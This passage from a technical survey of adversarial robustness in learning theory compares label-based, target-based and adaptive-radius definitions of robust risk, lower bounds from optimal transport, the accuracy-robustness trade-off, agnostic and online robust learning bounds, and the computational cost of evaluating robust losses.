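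Chowdhury and Urner also show when a fixed radius reduces accuracy only slightly. Their margin rate Φ(r) is the probability that a random input lies within r of a point that the margin-canonical classifier labels differently. If Φ(r) is at most ε, the label-based risk of the Bayes classifier exceeds its standard risk by at most ε. Any classifier that minimizes label-based risk does at least as well, and its standard risk cannot exceed its label-based risk, so its standard risk is within ε of the lowest possible. In the interval example Φ(r) = 2r, so the loss of accuracy is at most 10 percentage points at a radius of 0.05 and 1 point at 0.005. The two optimal classifiers also disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs if the labels are noise-free, but can disagree on half of them if the labels are noisy.

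### The neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, proposed essentially the same ideal classifier in concurrent work and called it the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier. The regions they protect are not balls. For an input x, the region V_x contains every point that is closer to x than to any input whose more probable label is different. (Inputs with evenly split labels count as different too.)

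They prove that this classifier keeps the accuracy of the Bayes classifier even when any change in its prediction inside V_x counts as an error. This holds because a point in V_x is closer to x than to the other class, so the nearest-input rule gives it x's label.

They also state that no equally accurate classifier can be constant on strictly larger regions around every input. In the interval with the gap, the regions of 0.4 and 0.6 meet at 0.5, so neither can grow without overlapping the other. Without the gap, the regions are smaller than they need to be. For example, the region of 0.9 stops at 0.7, halfway to the boundary, although the target's label stays the same down to 0.5.

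Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri define learning using slightly smaller regions. For a fixed κ below 1, the smaller region around x contains every point whose distance from x is less than κ times its distance from the other class. A learning rule is neighbourhood consistent if, for every distribution and every such κ, its accuracy under attack within these regions approaches the Bayes classifier's accuracy as the sample grows.

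The k-nearest-neighbour rule, which takes a majority vote among the k training examples closest to an input, can achieve this. As the sample size n grows, accuracy alone requires k to grow without limit while k/n shrinks to 0. Neighbourhood consistency also requires k to grow faster than log n. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that slower growth fails even when inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an input x has label 1 with probability x.

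Voting needs more neighbours here because an adversary can exploit even rare wrong majorities. If 20% of labels are wrong, a majority of 11 neighbours is wrong about 1.2% of the time. A million examples on the interval form about 90,000 separate groups of 11, so roughly a thousand short stretches get the wrong answer. These stretches barely reduce accuracy, but the protected regions of most inputs contain at least one of them, so the adversary can cause an error on most inputs. With 201 neighbours, wrong majorities away from the boundary practically disappear.

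Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) had already proved, in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, that for balls of a fixed radius, a constant k gives no robustness where labels are noisy. Their proof of robustness requires k on the order of √(dn log n), where d is the number of coordinates and n the number of examples. For one coordinate and a million examples, that is about 3,700 neighbours, up to a constant factor.

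Kernel classifiers, which weight every training example by its distance from the input, are neighbourhood consistent if the weight falls fast enough with distance and the kernel narrows slowly enough. Exponential weights fall fast enough. If the weight is inversely proportional to the cube of the distance, an example twice as far away keeps an eighth of the weight however narrow the kernel is, so many distant examples can together outweigh the nearest ones. Histogram classifiers, which divide the space into cells and assign each cell the majority label of its training examples, can fail because a cell in the gap between the classes contains no examples to determine its label.

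Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested two kernels on overlaid circles with 20% label noise. The exponential kernel approached 80% accuracy under attack, the best possible, for κ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A polynomial kernel remained accurate on unaltered inputs but became less robust as the protected regions grew. The test was small, with three trials of 20 points each.

### Keeping the radius and changing the comparison

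A fixed radius does no harm to the best classifier if the comparison itself allows for changes in the true label. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, compare the classifier with a base classifier g, which for images might be human vision. A perturbed input z counts as adversarial only if h(x) = g(x), g(z) = g(x) and h(z) ≠ g(x). With g as the target, this is the condition that Diochnos and colleagues call strong adversarial risk, with the standard errors taken out. Suggala and colleagues put those back by minimizing

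standard risk + λ · adversarial risk

If g is a Bayes classifier, it has an adversarial risk of 0 and the lowest possible standard risk. They prove that in this case every minimizer over all possible classifiers is a Bayes classifier, for any λ. With the label-based definition, a large λ can make the minimizers less accurate than a Bayes classifier if every Bayes classifier has a decision boundary within the adversary's reach.

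Ordinary training also aims for the lowest standard risk, but Suggala and colleagues show that a classifier can come very close to it and still be fragile. They conclude that adversarial training is still necessary. Suppose the label depends on a few coordinates, and a linear classifier adds weights of ±0.01 on 10,000 irrelevant ones, each containing noise of standard deviation 1. In one version of their Gaussian model, with class means at distance 3 from the origin, the extra weights raise the standard risk only from 0.13% to 0.22%. But an adversary who shifts every irrelevant coordinate by 0.18 can move the classifier's score by 18, twice its typical size. More than 99% of predictions then change, although the coordinates that determine the true label have not.

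Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, find a similar problem in the penalties used for training. Let p(x) be the true label probabilities at x, q(x) the model's, and D a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Adversarial training in effect minimizes the average of the largest D(p(x), q(z)) over z in U(x). Pang and colleagues replace this with the largest

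D(p(z), q(z))

and call its average the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE. Suppose a picture x is a cat with probability 0.9 and a perturbed version z is a cat with probability 0.7. A model that reports exactly these probabilities is penalized in adversarial training, because its 0.7 at z differs from the 0.9 at x. Its SCORE is 0. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the same mismatch as label noise, since the perturbed copy keeps the label assigned to x while the true label probabilities shift.

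If SCORE uses only the most probable label at each point, it is the target-based risk with the Bayes classifier as the target. The table gives the results for the original interval example. The second column counts errors within the full regions V_x.

| Classifier | Adaptive robust risk | Error within V_x | Suggala and colleagues (λ = 1) | Pang and colleagues (most probable label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
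| The target (threshold at 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold at 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The target has no error in any column, but the proposals disagree widely about a classifier that is almost right.

### Estimating what the loss depends on

A learner can compute the label-based loss from h, U(x) and one labelled example, but not any of these redefined losses. Chowdhury and Urner acknowledge that theirs is "not technically a valid loss function", because it depends on the Bayes classifier as well as on h, x and y. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri note that nobody can compute the regions V_x in practice.

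This also limits the use of the sample-size theorems for the label-based definition, because those theorems assume that the learner knows U(x). If the labels are noise-free and H contains the target, removing from each U(x) the points whose true label differs from x's makes any problem robustly realizable. But a learner that knew these trimmed sets would already know much of what it has to learn.

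Chowdhury and Urner's substitute uses the distance from each training example to the nearest example with a different label. They surround each example with a ball whose radius is a fraction c of that distance, and count an error if h gives any point in the ball a different label from the example's. If c is at most 1/2, balls around examples with different labels cannot overlap. For training, they add random points from each ball to the sample and give them the example's label.

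They prove that the one-nearest-neighbour rule, trained on this enlarged sample with c = 1/2, still reaches a standard risk near 0 when labels are noise-free. The title of the published version, *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022), is based on this result. The theorem does not bound the adaptive robust risk. The sample size it requires grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, and for ten coordinates one factor in that size is about six billion.

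Label noise makes the substitute's balls too small. With 1,000 examples on the interval and 5% of labels wrong, a typical correctly labelled example has a wrongly labelled one about 0.01 away. Its ball therefore has a radius of about 0.005, although the boundary is 0.25 away on average. More data would shrink the ball further. The k-nearest-neighbour rule avoids this because correct labels nearby outvote isolated wrong ones.

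Chowdhury and Urner tested the method on small neural networks with c = 2/3 and compared it with balls of various fixed sizes. The adaptive balls gave the lowest estimated adaptive robust risk on four of five synthetic datasets. On one of those four, made of sine curves, they reduced this risk from 0.29 to 0.14 and the standard risk from 0.104 to 0.038, relative to training without added points. On six small real datasets, the adaptive balls gave the lowest standard risk or tied for it every time, but gave the lowest adaptive robust risk on only two. On the heart disease and Parkinson's data, training without added points gave a lower adaptive robust risk than the adaptive balls did.

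Suggala and colleagues suggest querying the base classifier, or replacing it with a "teacher" network trained on plenty of related data, but leave the design of such algorithms to future work. If the teacher is wrong, a large λ pulls the learner towards its mistakes.

Pang and colleagues would need to know how p changes with the input, and their attempts to estimate this were too noisy to use. They therefore choose a D that obeys the triangle inequality:

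D(p(z), q(z)) ≤ D(p(z), p(x)) + D(p(x), q(z))

The first term on the right does not depend on the model. Let C be the average of its largest value over z in U(x). SCORE is at most the adversarial training error plus C, so reducing that error lowers an upper bound on SCORE. SCORE is also at least the difference between C and the adversarial training error, so once the error falls below C, reducing it further raises this lower bound. In a one-dimensional demonstration with C at about 0.12, SCORE began to rise roughly when the training error fell below C.

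In practice, Pang and colleagues still compare the model's output at z with the label of x, but they replace the usual penalty with squared error. For TRADES on CIFAR-10, squared error and a cap on large losses together raised accuracy on unaltered images from 81.47% to 83.75%. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, rose from 49.14% to 49.57%. These gains are evidence for the new penalty more than for the new definition. For evaluation, Pang and colleagues assume that the most probable label never changes within U(x), which makes the label-based and target-based risks equal. They also say a trade-off between accuracy and robustness remains when training data are limited.

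*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) makes the protected region depend on direction as well as position. The paper calls a direction from x unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label. For each unsafe direction, it divides the distance a perturbation moves x in that direction by the distance to the boundary. The largest of these ratios is the perturbation's threat. In the interval example, moving x from 0.3 to 0.4 has a threat of 0.5 because it covers half the distance to the boundary, while moving x down from 0.3 has a threat of 0.

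A perturbation with a threat below 1 cannot change the true label. If it did, its direction would be unsafe and the boundary in that direction would be no farther away than the perturbation's length, so its threat would be at least 1. The true labelling function therefore has a label-based risk of 0 when the adversary is limited to threats below 1.

This guarantee requires knowing the true boundary. For images, Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the unsafe directions from training examples with other labels. In their ImageNet experiments, the estimated threat was low for noise, blur and compression that changed pixels a great deal without changing the label, but not for perturbations that changed the label. The sets of low-threat perturbations are convex, so existing attacks are easy to adapt to them.

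### Inputs close to the boundary

In the interval example, the adaptive proposals give an input at 0.49 a protected radius of at most 0.01. An adversary who moves it to 0.51 changes its true label, and none of the redefinitions counts this as an error. One input in ten lies within 0.05 of the boundary and so gets a smaller protected radius than under the fixed-radius definition.

Suggala and colleagues reply that a perturbation that changes the true label should not count as adversarial. This works if the label is meant to describe the altered input, but it does not help someone who needs the label of the original, like the office that receives a form with forged ticks. Chowdhury and Urner want a classifier to be as robust as possible everywhere, and near the boundary more stability would mean more mistakes. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri leave open whether another formulation could balance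 accuracy and robustness better for all distributions.

Where there are no data, the ideal classifier in both 2021 papers follows a convention about distance, which may be wrong. If the true boundary in the interval with the gap is at 0.42, the margin-canonical classifier still puts it at 0.5. The true labelling function then changes value inside the ball around every input with label 0, so its adaptive robust risk is 0.50. The redefinitions that compare h with the true label at z would correctly give the true labelling function a risk of 0, but no sample from this distribution shows where the boundary is.

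## Sample size and achievable error when robust realizability fails

Robust realizability fails when the label-based risk of every hypothesis in H is above some fixed positive number. This can happen for three reasons, each with its own remedy.

Inputs with different labels may lie too close together for any classifier to reach zero label-based risk. In the interval example, the lowest possible risk is 0.10. A larger H does not lower this minimum, but a smaller radius does. The minimum is 2r at radius r, so it falls to 0.04 at r = 0.02. It stays above 0 for every positive r because the two labels meet at 0.5.

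The labels may be noisy, so that the same input sometimes has label 0 and sometimes label 1. Every classifier then makes some errors, even on unaltered inputs. A larger class or a smaller radius would not change that, but cleaner labels or inputs that carry more information about the label would.

Robust realizability can also fail because H lacks a robust classifier that exists outside it. Suppose the interval has no data between 0.4 and 0.6, and H contains only the thresholds up to 0.42. The lowest label-based risk in H is then 0.0375. Adding the threshold at 0.5 to H lowers this risk to 0. Reducing the radius to 0.02 also lowers it to 0, because the adversary can then no longer push inputs from below 0.4 as far as 0.42.

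| Reason for failure | Example | Lowest risk in H, radius 0.05 | Same H, radius 0.02 | All classifiers, radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes too close | Interval without a gap | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Noisy labels | Interval with a gap, 10% of labels flipped | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Class too small | Interval with a gap, thresholds up to 0.42 | 0.0375 | 0 | 0 |

A real problem can combine label noise, points from different classes that lie close together, and a hypothesis class H that is too limited. Let B be the lowest standard risk of any classifier and A the lowest label-based risk of any classifier. Then noise contributes B to the lowest label-based risk in H, closeness contributes A − B, and the limits of H contribute the rest. More training data lowers none of these. A larger class can reduce the error due to H, but it usually has a higher VC dimension and so needs more examples.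 A smaller radius can reduce the error due to closeness, but it protects against a weaker adversary.

### The interval with noisy labels

If the inputs come from the original interval, without a gap, and each label is wrong with probability 0.10, independently of the input, then the threshold at 0.5 has a standard risk of 0.10.

The classifier's label-based risk is 0.19. For inputs between 0.45 and 0.55, the adversary can make the classifier output either 0 or 1, so it can always force a mismatch with the recorded label. These inputs contribute 0.10 to the risk. On the other 90% of inputs, the adversary cannot change the prediction, and the classifier is wrong only where the label was flipped, which contributes 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. Adding the standard risk and the boundary error gives the same total. The standard risk is 0.10, and the boundary error, which is the probability that an input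 is both unstable and correctly classified, is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09.

| Classifier | Standard risk | Prediction-change risk | Label-based risk | Target-based risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Threshold at 0.52 | 0.116 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The prediction-change column is the same as without noise, because that definition ignores labels. The target-based column is also the same, but only because the example defines a true label separately from the recorded one. If the outcomes themselves are random, as when two patients with identical measurements have different outcomes, there is no true label to compare with. Using the Bayes classifier as the target would give the same column, but the threshold at 0.5 would then count as error-free even though it mispredicts one outcome in ten.

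Under the label-based definition, label noise also lowers the radius above which the constant classifier has a lower risk than the threshold at 0.5. With a fraction ν of labels flipped, the threshold has a risk of 2r + (1 − 2r)ν, while the constant's risk stays at 0.50. Without noise, the constant has the lower risk once r exceeds 0.25. This crossover radius falls to about 0.22 with 10% noise and about 0.083 with 40% noise.

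### The lowest label-based risk of any classifier

The pairing argument used earlier for the interval and for parity functions extends to every distribution. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned it into an exact formula for two equally common labels. Pydi and Jog (2020), in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, derived the same result in a different way. Let x₀ be a random input with label 0 and x₁ a random input with label 1. Then

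lowest label-based risk = ½ · max Pr[ U(x₀) and U(x₁) overlap ]

The maximum is over all ways of pairing inputs labeled 0 with inputs labeled 1. This is an optimal transport problem, in which two distributions are matched so that the average cost of a pair is as small as possible. Here, a pair has cost 0 if the adversary can move both inputs to a common point and cost 1 otherwise. The lowest risk is (1 − C)/2, where C is the smallest possible average cost.

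For a finite list of equally likely inputs, suppose a line joins any two inputs that have different labels and overlapping perturbation sets. A classifier must fail on at least one end of every line, since it gives only one answer at a point the two sets share. Conversely, if a set of inputs contains at least one end of every line, some classifier is right throughout the perturbation sets of all the other inputs, because among those inputs no perturbation set with label 0 overlaps one with label 1. The smallest possible number of failures is therefore the size of the smallest such set. By König's theorem, this equals the largest number of lines that share no endpoints, which is the best pairing.

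In the noise-free interval, the earlier pairing matches a fifth of each label, so the formula gives ½ × 0.2 = 0.10.

With 10% noise, the best pairing has four parts:

- inputs from 0.5 to 0.55 with label 1, paired with inputs 0.1 lower that have label 0 (0.045 of the distribution)
- inputs from 0.45 to 0.5 with label 0, paired with inputs 0.1 higher that have label 1 (0.045)
- inputs below 0.5 with the flipped label 1, paired with label-0 inputs at the same place, or 0.1 lower if they lie above 0.4 (0.05)
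- inputs above 0.5 with the flipped label 0, paired in the mirror-image way (0.05)

No input appears in two pairs, and the total is 0.19. So no classifier, including a neural network, can do better than the threshold at 0.5, and a larger sample would not help.

As another simple example, suppose that inputs with label 0 are normally distributed around −3 and those with label 1 around 3, both with standard deviation 1. The best boundary is at 0, and the adversary in effect moves each mean towards it by r. The lowest label-based risk is Φ(r − 3), which is 0.13% at r = 0, 2.3% at r = 1 and 50% at r = 3. Robust realizability never holds exactly, because the classes overlap slightly even without an adversary, but the lowest risk is close to zero at small radii.

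The formula has no counterpart under the other two definitions, because some classifier always brings their risks down to 0.

### A distribution on which accuracy and robustness conflict

In the noisy interval, the threshold at 0.5 has both the lowest standard risk and the lowest label-based risk. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) constructed a distribution on which no classifier can come close to the minimum of both risks.

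The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate of the input equals y with probability q and −y otherwise. Each of n further coordinates is y times a small number μ plus independent noise of standard deviation 1. With q = 0.95, n = 10,000 and μ = 0.03, each further coordinate alone predicts y barely better than chance, but their average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches y 99.87% of the time. The first coordinate alone matches y 95% of the time.

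An adversary that can change every coordinate by up to 2μ = 0.06 cannot alter the sign of the first coordinate, but it can subtract 0.06y from each of the others. Those coordinates then vary around −0.03y, with the same distribution as they would have for the opposite label. A classifier that relies on their average is now wrong 99.87% of the time.

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier:

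accuracy under attack ≤ q/(1 − q) · standard risk

The proof compares two situations that look identical to the classifier. In one, the input has label +1 and its first coordinate is correctly +1, but the adversary has changed the other coordinates to suggest −1. In the other, the input is unaltered, its label is −1, and its first coordinate is wrongly +1. The correct answers are opposite, so a classifier that is right in one case is wrong in the other. The attacked case is q/(1 − q) times as common as the unaltered one, or 19 times here. A classifier with a standard risk of 1% therefore has an accuracy of at most 19% under attack.

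The lowest label-based risk here is 5%. The adversary cannot make inputs with different first coordinates look alike, so the best pairing matches each input whose first coordinate is misleading with one that has the opposite label and the same first coordinate. Inputs with a misleading first coordinate make up 5% of the distribution, and the classifier that uses only the first coordinate attains this bound. The lowest standard risk is about 0.05%, so nearly all of the 5% arises because inputs with opposite labels are close enough for the adversary to make them look alike. A smaller radius can remove this part of the risk, but a larger hypothesis class cannot. Halving the radius to 0.03 does not reduce it at all, because the adversary can still move the weak coordinates of both labels to the same distribution around 0.

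Whether the conflict remains under the target-based definition depends on what the true label of an attacked input is. We first take it to be the label given by the Bayes classifier, which weighs all the coordinates but uses only the sign of the first one.

| Classifier | Standard risk | Label-based risk | Target-based risk (Bayes classifier as target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0.05% | 99.4% | 0 |
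| Average of the weak coordinates | 0.13% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| First coordinate alone | 5% | 5% | 99.4% |

With this target the conflict disappears, because the Bayes classifier has the lowest risk in both the first and last columns. The classifier with the lowest label-based risk now does very badly. After the attack, 10,000 coordinates point to one label and a single coordinate points to the other, and this classifier predicts the minority label while the target follows the majority.

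The same holds for any noise-free problem with a target concept, because the target minimizes both standard risk and target-based risk.

But the Bayes classifier may be the wrong target. Suppose that y is the animal in a photograph, the first coordinate is its shape and the weak coordinates are its texture. Repainting the texture does not change the animal, so the correct answer is still y. No function of the altered picture can always return y, because an unaltered photograph of the other kind of animal, with a misleading shape, could look the same. Only the original picture's label determines the correct answer, and the conflict remains. One could instead declare that shape alone determines the true label. The first coordinate would then be the target and have a target-based risk of 0, but it would still predict the recorded labels less accurately than texture does. So the target-based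 definition removes the conflict only when the target is also the most accurate predictor of the labels.

Gourdeau cites this result when comparing the two definitions. According to her, label-based guarantees give stability but perhaps sacrifice accuracy, while target-based guarantees usually give higher accuracy.

### From robustly realizable to agnostic learning

Let R\* be the lowest label-based risk in H. An agnostic learner must reach a risk of at most R\* + ε. Montasser and colleagues showed in 2019 that any learner for the robustly realizable case can be turned into an agnostic one, adapting an argument that David, Moran and Yehudayoff had made for ordinary learning.

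1. Run robust ERM on the whole training sample of m examples. The examples on which its output has no robust error are the largest subsample that any classifier in H fits robustly.
2. Give the examples in this subsample equal weights. The subsample is robustly realizable under any weights, so the original learner can produce a classifier whose robust errors carry at most a third of the weight.
3. Lower the weight of every example that this classifier gets right throughout U(x), by a factor of about 0.78, and train again. After about 48 ln m rounds, more than half of the classifiers are robustly right on each example in the subsample.
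4. Output the majority vote. It fits the whole subsample robustly, so on the full sample it has no more robust errors than the best classifier in H.

In the noisy interval with 1,000 examples, the first step discards about 190. Roughly 100 of these lie within 0.05 of the chosen threshold, and the other 90 have flipped labels. The remaining 810 have clean labels and leave a gap 0.1 wide around the threshold. They therefore look like a sample from a robustly realizable distribution, although the underlying distribution is not robustly realizable.

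The final step of the proof shows that the vote also does well on new inputs. If the original learner needs M examples in step 2, then M times the number of rounds is enough to rebuild the vote. As in the compression argument for the realizable case, a vote that depends on few examples cannot fit a large sample much better than it fits new data. With probability at least 1 − δ, its risk exceeds R\* by at most about

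2 · √( (48·M·(ln m)² + ln(2/δ)) / m )

The constants are far too large for practical use. Even if M were only 10 and the classifiers were thresholds on a line, the bound would not fall to 0.05 until about 290 million examples. The reduction still establishes that agnostic robust learning is possible whenever realizable robust learning is, and that the number of examples needed grows as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

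*Realizable Learning is All You Need* gives a different conversion that does not use boosting. It draws unlabelled inputs, runs the realizable learner on every subset of them with every labelling that H allows, and keeps whichever output has the fewest robust errors on a separate labelled sample. The subsets are necessary because the best classifier h′ in H may not be robust on every input even when its own answers serve as labels. Let μ be the probability of inputs on which h′ gives more than one answer within U(x), and let e be its error rate on the others. Its label-based risk is then

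R\* = μ + (1 − μ)·e

In the noisy interval, μ and e are both 0.10, which again gives 0.19. One of the subsets contains exactly the inputs x for which h′ is constant on U(x). When the realizable learner is trained on that subset with labels from h′, it comes close to h′ on those inputs, and h′ already fails on all other inputs.

This method also works when the distribution belongs to a restricted family, for which the usual tools of learning theory may not apply. This generality requires more data. With the best realizable learners, the method's bound on the number of labelled examples grows as d/ε³.

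### The agnostic bounds of 2026

Combined with the realizable learner of 2019, the first conversion gave a bound proportional to d·d\*/ε², up to logarithmic factors, and so possibly exponential in d. Montasser replaced that learner with bagging in August 2026. The excess over R\* is then at most a constant times

√( (d·log² m + log(1/δ)) / m )

The output is a majority vote over majority votes, and the algorithm runs robust ERM on the order of d\*·(log m + log(1/δ)) times.

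Hanneke and Shaeiri removed the remaining logarithmic factor a month later, without using the conversion. Their improper learner satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

risk ≤ R\* + C·( √( R\*·(d + log(1/δ))/m ) + (d + log(1/δ))/m )

for a constant C that does not depend on the class, the distribution or the perturbation sets. The number of examples needed to come within ε of R\* is therefore on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε². This matches ordinary agnostic learning, so no bound that holds for all perturbation sets can be better by more than a constant factor.

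The bound also shows how sample size depends on the degree of failure. When R\* = 0, the square-root term vanishes, leaving the realizable rate. With C = 1 for illustration, d = 10, δ = 0.05 and 60,000 examples, the permitted excess is 0.02 percentage points if R\* is 0, 0.17 if R\* is 1%, and 0.66 if R\* is 19%. A small departure from robust realizability therefore requires only a little extra data.

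The realizable proof relied on robust ERM making no robust errors on its training examples. That is no longer true, so Hanneke and Shaeiri change how the classifiers vote. They still train classifiers on random halves of the sample, but they record the share that output 1 at each point and use a separate set of examples to choose the cut-off instead of fixing it at one half.

A majority vote, which fixes the cut-off at one half, could double the error. Suppose that, averaged over inputs x, 19% of the classifiers are wrong at the worst z in U(x). The majority could then be wrong on as many as 38% of inputs, if half of the classifiers are wrong on those and none on the others. If the cut-off is instead chosen at random between 0 and 1, the probability of a robust error on any example is exactly the share of classifiers that are wrong at the worst z, so the average risk is 19%. At least one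 fixed cut-off must do as well as this average, and the extra examples are used to find one that does nearly as well.

These theorems guarantee only a risk close to R\*, which may be large. For parity functions on uniformly random strings, when the adversary can flip one bit, the only robust member of the class is the function that always returns 0, and its label-based risk is ½ when the labels come from any other parity. An agnostic learner then guarantees a risk near ½, which a constant classifier achieves without any data. If H contains only parities that depend on at least one bit, R\* is 1 and every classifier satisfies the guarantee.

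An improper learner can do better than every member of H, but the theorems do not guarantee that it will, and its error can never fall below the optimal-transport bound. A reader who sees that a class is "agnostically robustly learnable" therefore still needs to know how large R\* is for the data at hand.

### Why the target-based definition has no agreed agnostic version

Without target realizability, the labels may come from a target concept c outside H, or there may be no target concept at all.

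If c exists but lies outside H, the target-based formula still makes sense, and one can ask a learner to come within ε of the best member of H. The obstacle is that random examples can provide too little information. They could not distinguish the two dictators even when both were in the class, and allowing more possible targets makes this no easier.

If labels are random given the input, c(z) in the formula is undefined. Gourdeau describes the target-based notion as relying on a ground-truth function and develops the theory for that case. Several substitutes for c(z) are possible, and they give different results.

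- *A random truth.* Draw a true label for every point independently, using the noise rate at that point. The adversary can then look for a point in U(x) where the noise contradicts the classifier. With 10% noise on strings of 100 bits and one permitted flip, U(x) contains 101 strings, and the adversary finds such a string with a probability of at least 99.99%. On the interval, where U(x) is infinite, every classifier has a risk of 1.
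- *The Bayes classifier.* This gives the numbers in the table for the noisy interval and underlies several of the redefinitions in the previous section. It leaves the target undefined where there are no data and where both labels are equally likely.
- *The best classifier in H.* All thresholds between 0.45 and 0.55 tie for the lowest label-based risk in the interval, and each would give a different target. If H is badly chosen, even its best member is a poor standard of truth.
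- *The worst noise rate.* For each x, take the highest probability, over z in U(x), that a fresh label at z would differ from h(z). In the noisy interval this gives 0.10 for the threshold at 0.5, 0.196 for the one at 0.52 and 0.54 for the constant 0. The ranking is sensible, but the learner has to know label probabilities at points that may never occur.

The label-based definition avoids the choice, because each example comes with the label against which predictions are judged. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* adopts this definition for both the realizable and the agnostic setting. Its proof compares a learned classifier with the best classifier, h′, at the altered input, which is a target-based comparison with h′ as the target. But it makes this comparison only on inputs where h′ gives a single answer throughout U(x), and there the two definitions agree. The comparison works because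 the proof counts all other inputs as errors, and those are the inputs on which a separate target-based theory would be of interest.

### Learning from a stream

All the bounds so far assume that training and future inputs come from the same distribution. *Robust Online Learning* drops this assumption. In each round, the adversary shows the learner an altered input z, and the learner predicts a label. The adversary then reveals an original input x, with z in U(x), and its label y. It may choose x and y after seeing the prediction. The paper uses the label-based definition, so the prediction counts as a mistake if it differs from y.

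If some classifier in H has no robust loss on the whole stream, the smallest mistake bound a learner can guarantee is L, which depends on H and the perturbation sets. L is the largest number of rounds for which the adversary can keep both labels possible. In each of these rounds, it needs two inputs with overlapping perturbation sets, one it can reveal with label 0 and the other with label 1. Whichever it reveals, some classifier in H must still fit everything revealed so far.

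For thresholds on the interval, L is infinite although the VC dimension is 1. Suppose the adversary can move inputs by 0.05. It shows the learner the midpoint z of the range where the threshold may still lie. If the learner predicts 1, the adversary reveals x = z − 0.05 with label 0, and the threshold must be above z. If the learner predicts 0, it reveals x = z + 0.05 with label 1, and the threshold must be at z or below. Each round halves the range and forces the learner to make a mistake, and the adversary can continue indefinitely. If H contains only 1,024 evenly spaced thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9, the adversary has to stop after ten rounds.

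Thresholds have the same problem in ordinary online learning, so robustness is not what makes this hard. If a classifier has no robust loss, it labels both x and z correctly, so the learner can treat z as an ordinary input with label y. The learner then makes no more mistakes than the Littlestone dimension, which is the counterpart of L without an adversary's perturbations. L can be much smaller, as with parities on n bits with one permitted flip, where the Littlestone dimension is n but L is 0 because only the constant 0 is ever robust.

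Without robust realizability, *Robust Online Learning* measures regret, the number of mistakes beyond the total robust loss of the best classifier in H. Over T rounds, the lowest expected regret a learner can guarantee is between √(T·L) and √(T·L·log T), up to constant factors. The upper bound again relies on the largest robustly realizable part of the data. On those rounds, a learner that updates only after mistakes updates at most L times. These rounds can't be identified in advance, so the algorithm runs one copy of the learner for every set of at most L rounds and gives more weight to the copies that have done well.

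The comparison has the same limitation as the agnostic bounds. Suppose a million inputs arrive from the noisy interval, H contains the 1,024 thresholds, and L is 10. The best threshold makes about 190,000 mistakes, and the regret bound adds about 12,000 more, up to a constant factor. The comparison also favors the learner, which incurs a loss only if it misclassifies the z it saw, whereas the best classifier incurs one whenever it would misclassify any z in U(x).

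A learner may not know the perturbation sets either. If the stream is robustly realizable for one of G candidate families of sets, *Robust Online Learning* guarantees at most (L + 1)·log₂ G mistakes, where L is the value for the correct family. With eight candidate radii and L = 10 at the correct one, the bound is 33 mistakes. The guarantee still requires robust realizability at one of the candidate radii.

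The paper leaves open whether learning remains possible if the adversary never reveals x. When the Littlestone dimension is finite, learning is possible with or without robust realizability. The learner can treat z as an ordinary input, because a classifier's error on z is never more than its robust loss on x. The question remains open for classes with an infinite Littlestone dimension and a finite L.

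## Computational cost with and without robust realizability

The earlier sections bound the number of examples a learner needs, not its computing time. A learner with enough examples may still take far too long to find a good classifier. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, so doubling the size multiplies the time by at most a fixed factor.

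### Evaluating a loss on one input

Testing h at an input x means running it on members of U(x) until its output differs from h(x), under the prediction-change definition, or from y, under the label-based definition. This search can be long. With 100-bit strings, an adversary that can flip up to three bits can reach 166,751 strings, and one that can flip up to ten can reach about 19 trillion.

The target-based loss requires the same search and also the true label of every string in it. Gourdeau and colleagues note that a learner with membership queries can get these labels when the inputs are strings of bits. On real-valued inputs, U(x) is infinite. If all coordinates are fractions, a program can check U(x) one point at a time and stop when it finds a point where h and c disagree, but it runs forever if they agree everywhere. Gourdeau and colleagues conclude that the target-based loss is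 not computable in general. They find it unclear how to evaluate even the label-based loss over all the real numbers without further assumptions. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn had proved that minimizing the robust loss on a sample of polynomial size is enough for robust learning, but a learner can only do this if it can compute the loss.

Assumptions about h and c can make the search finite. Suppose inputs lie on the unit interval, the adversary can move an input by at most 0.05, and the learner knows that any disagreement between h and c inside U(x) spans an interval at least 0.001 long. Then about 100 queries, spaced 0.001 apart, are enough to determine the target-based loss at x.

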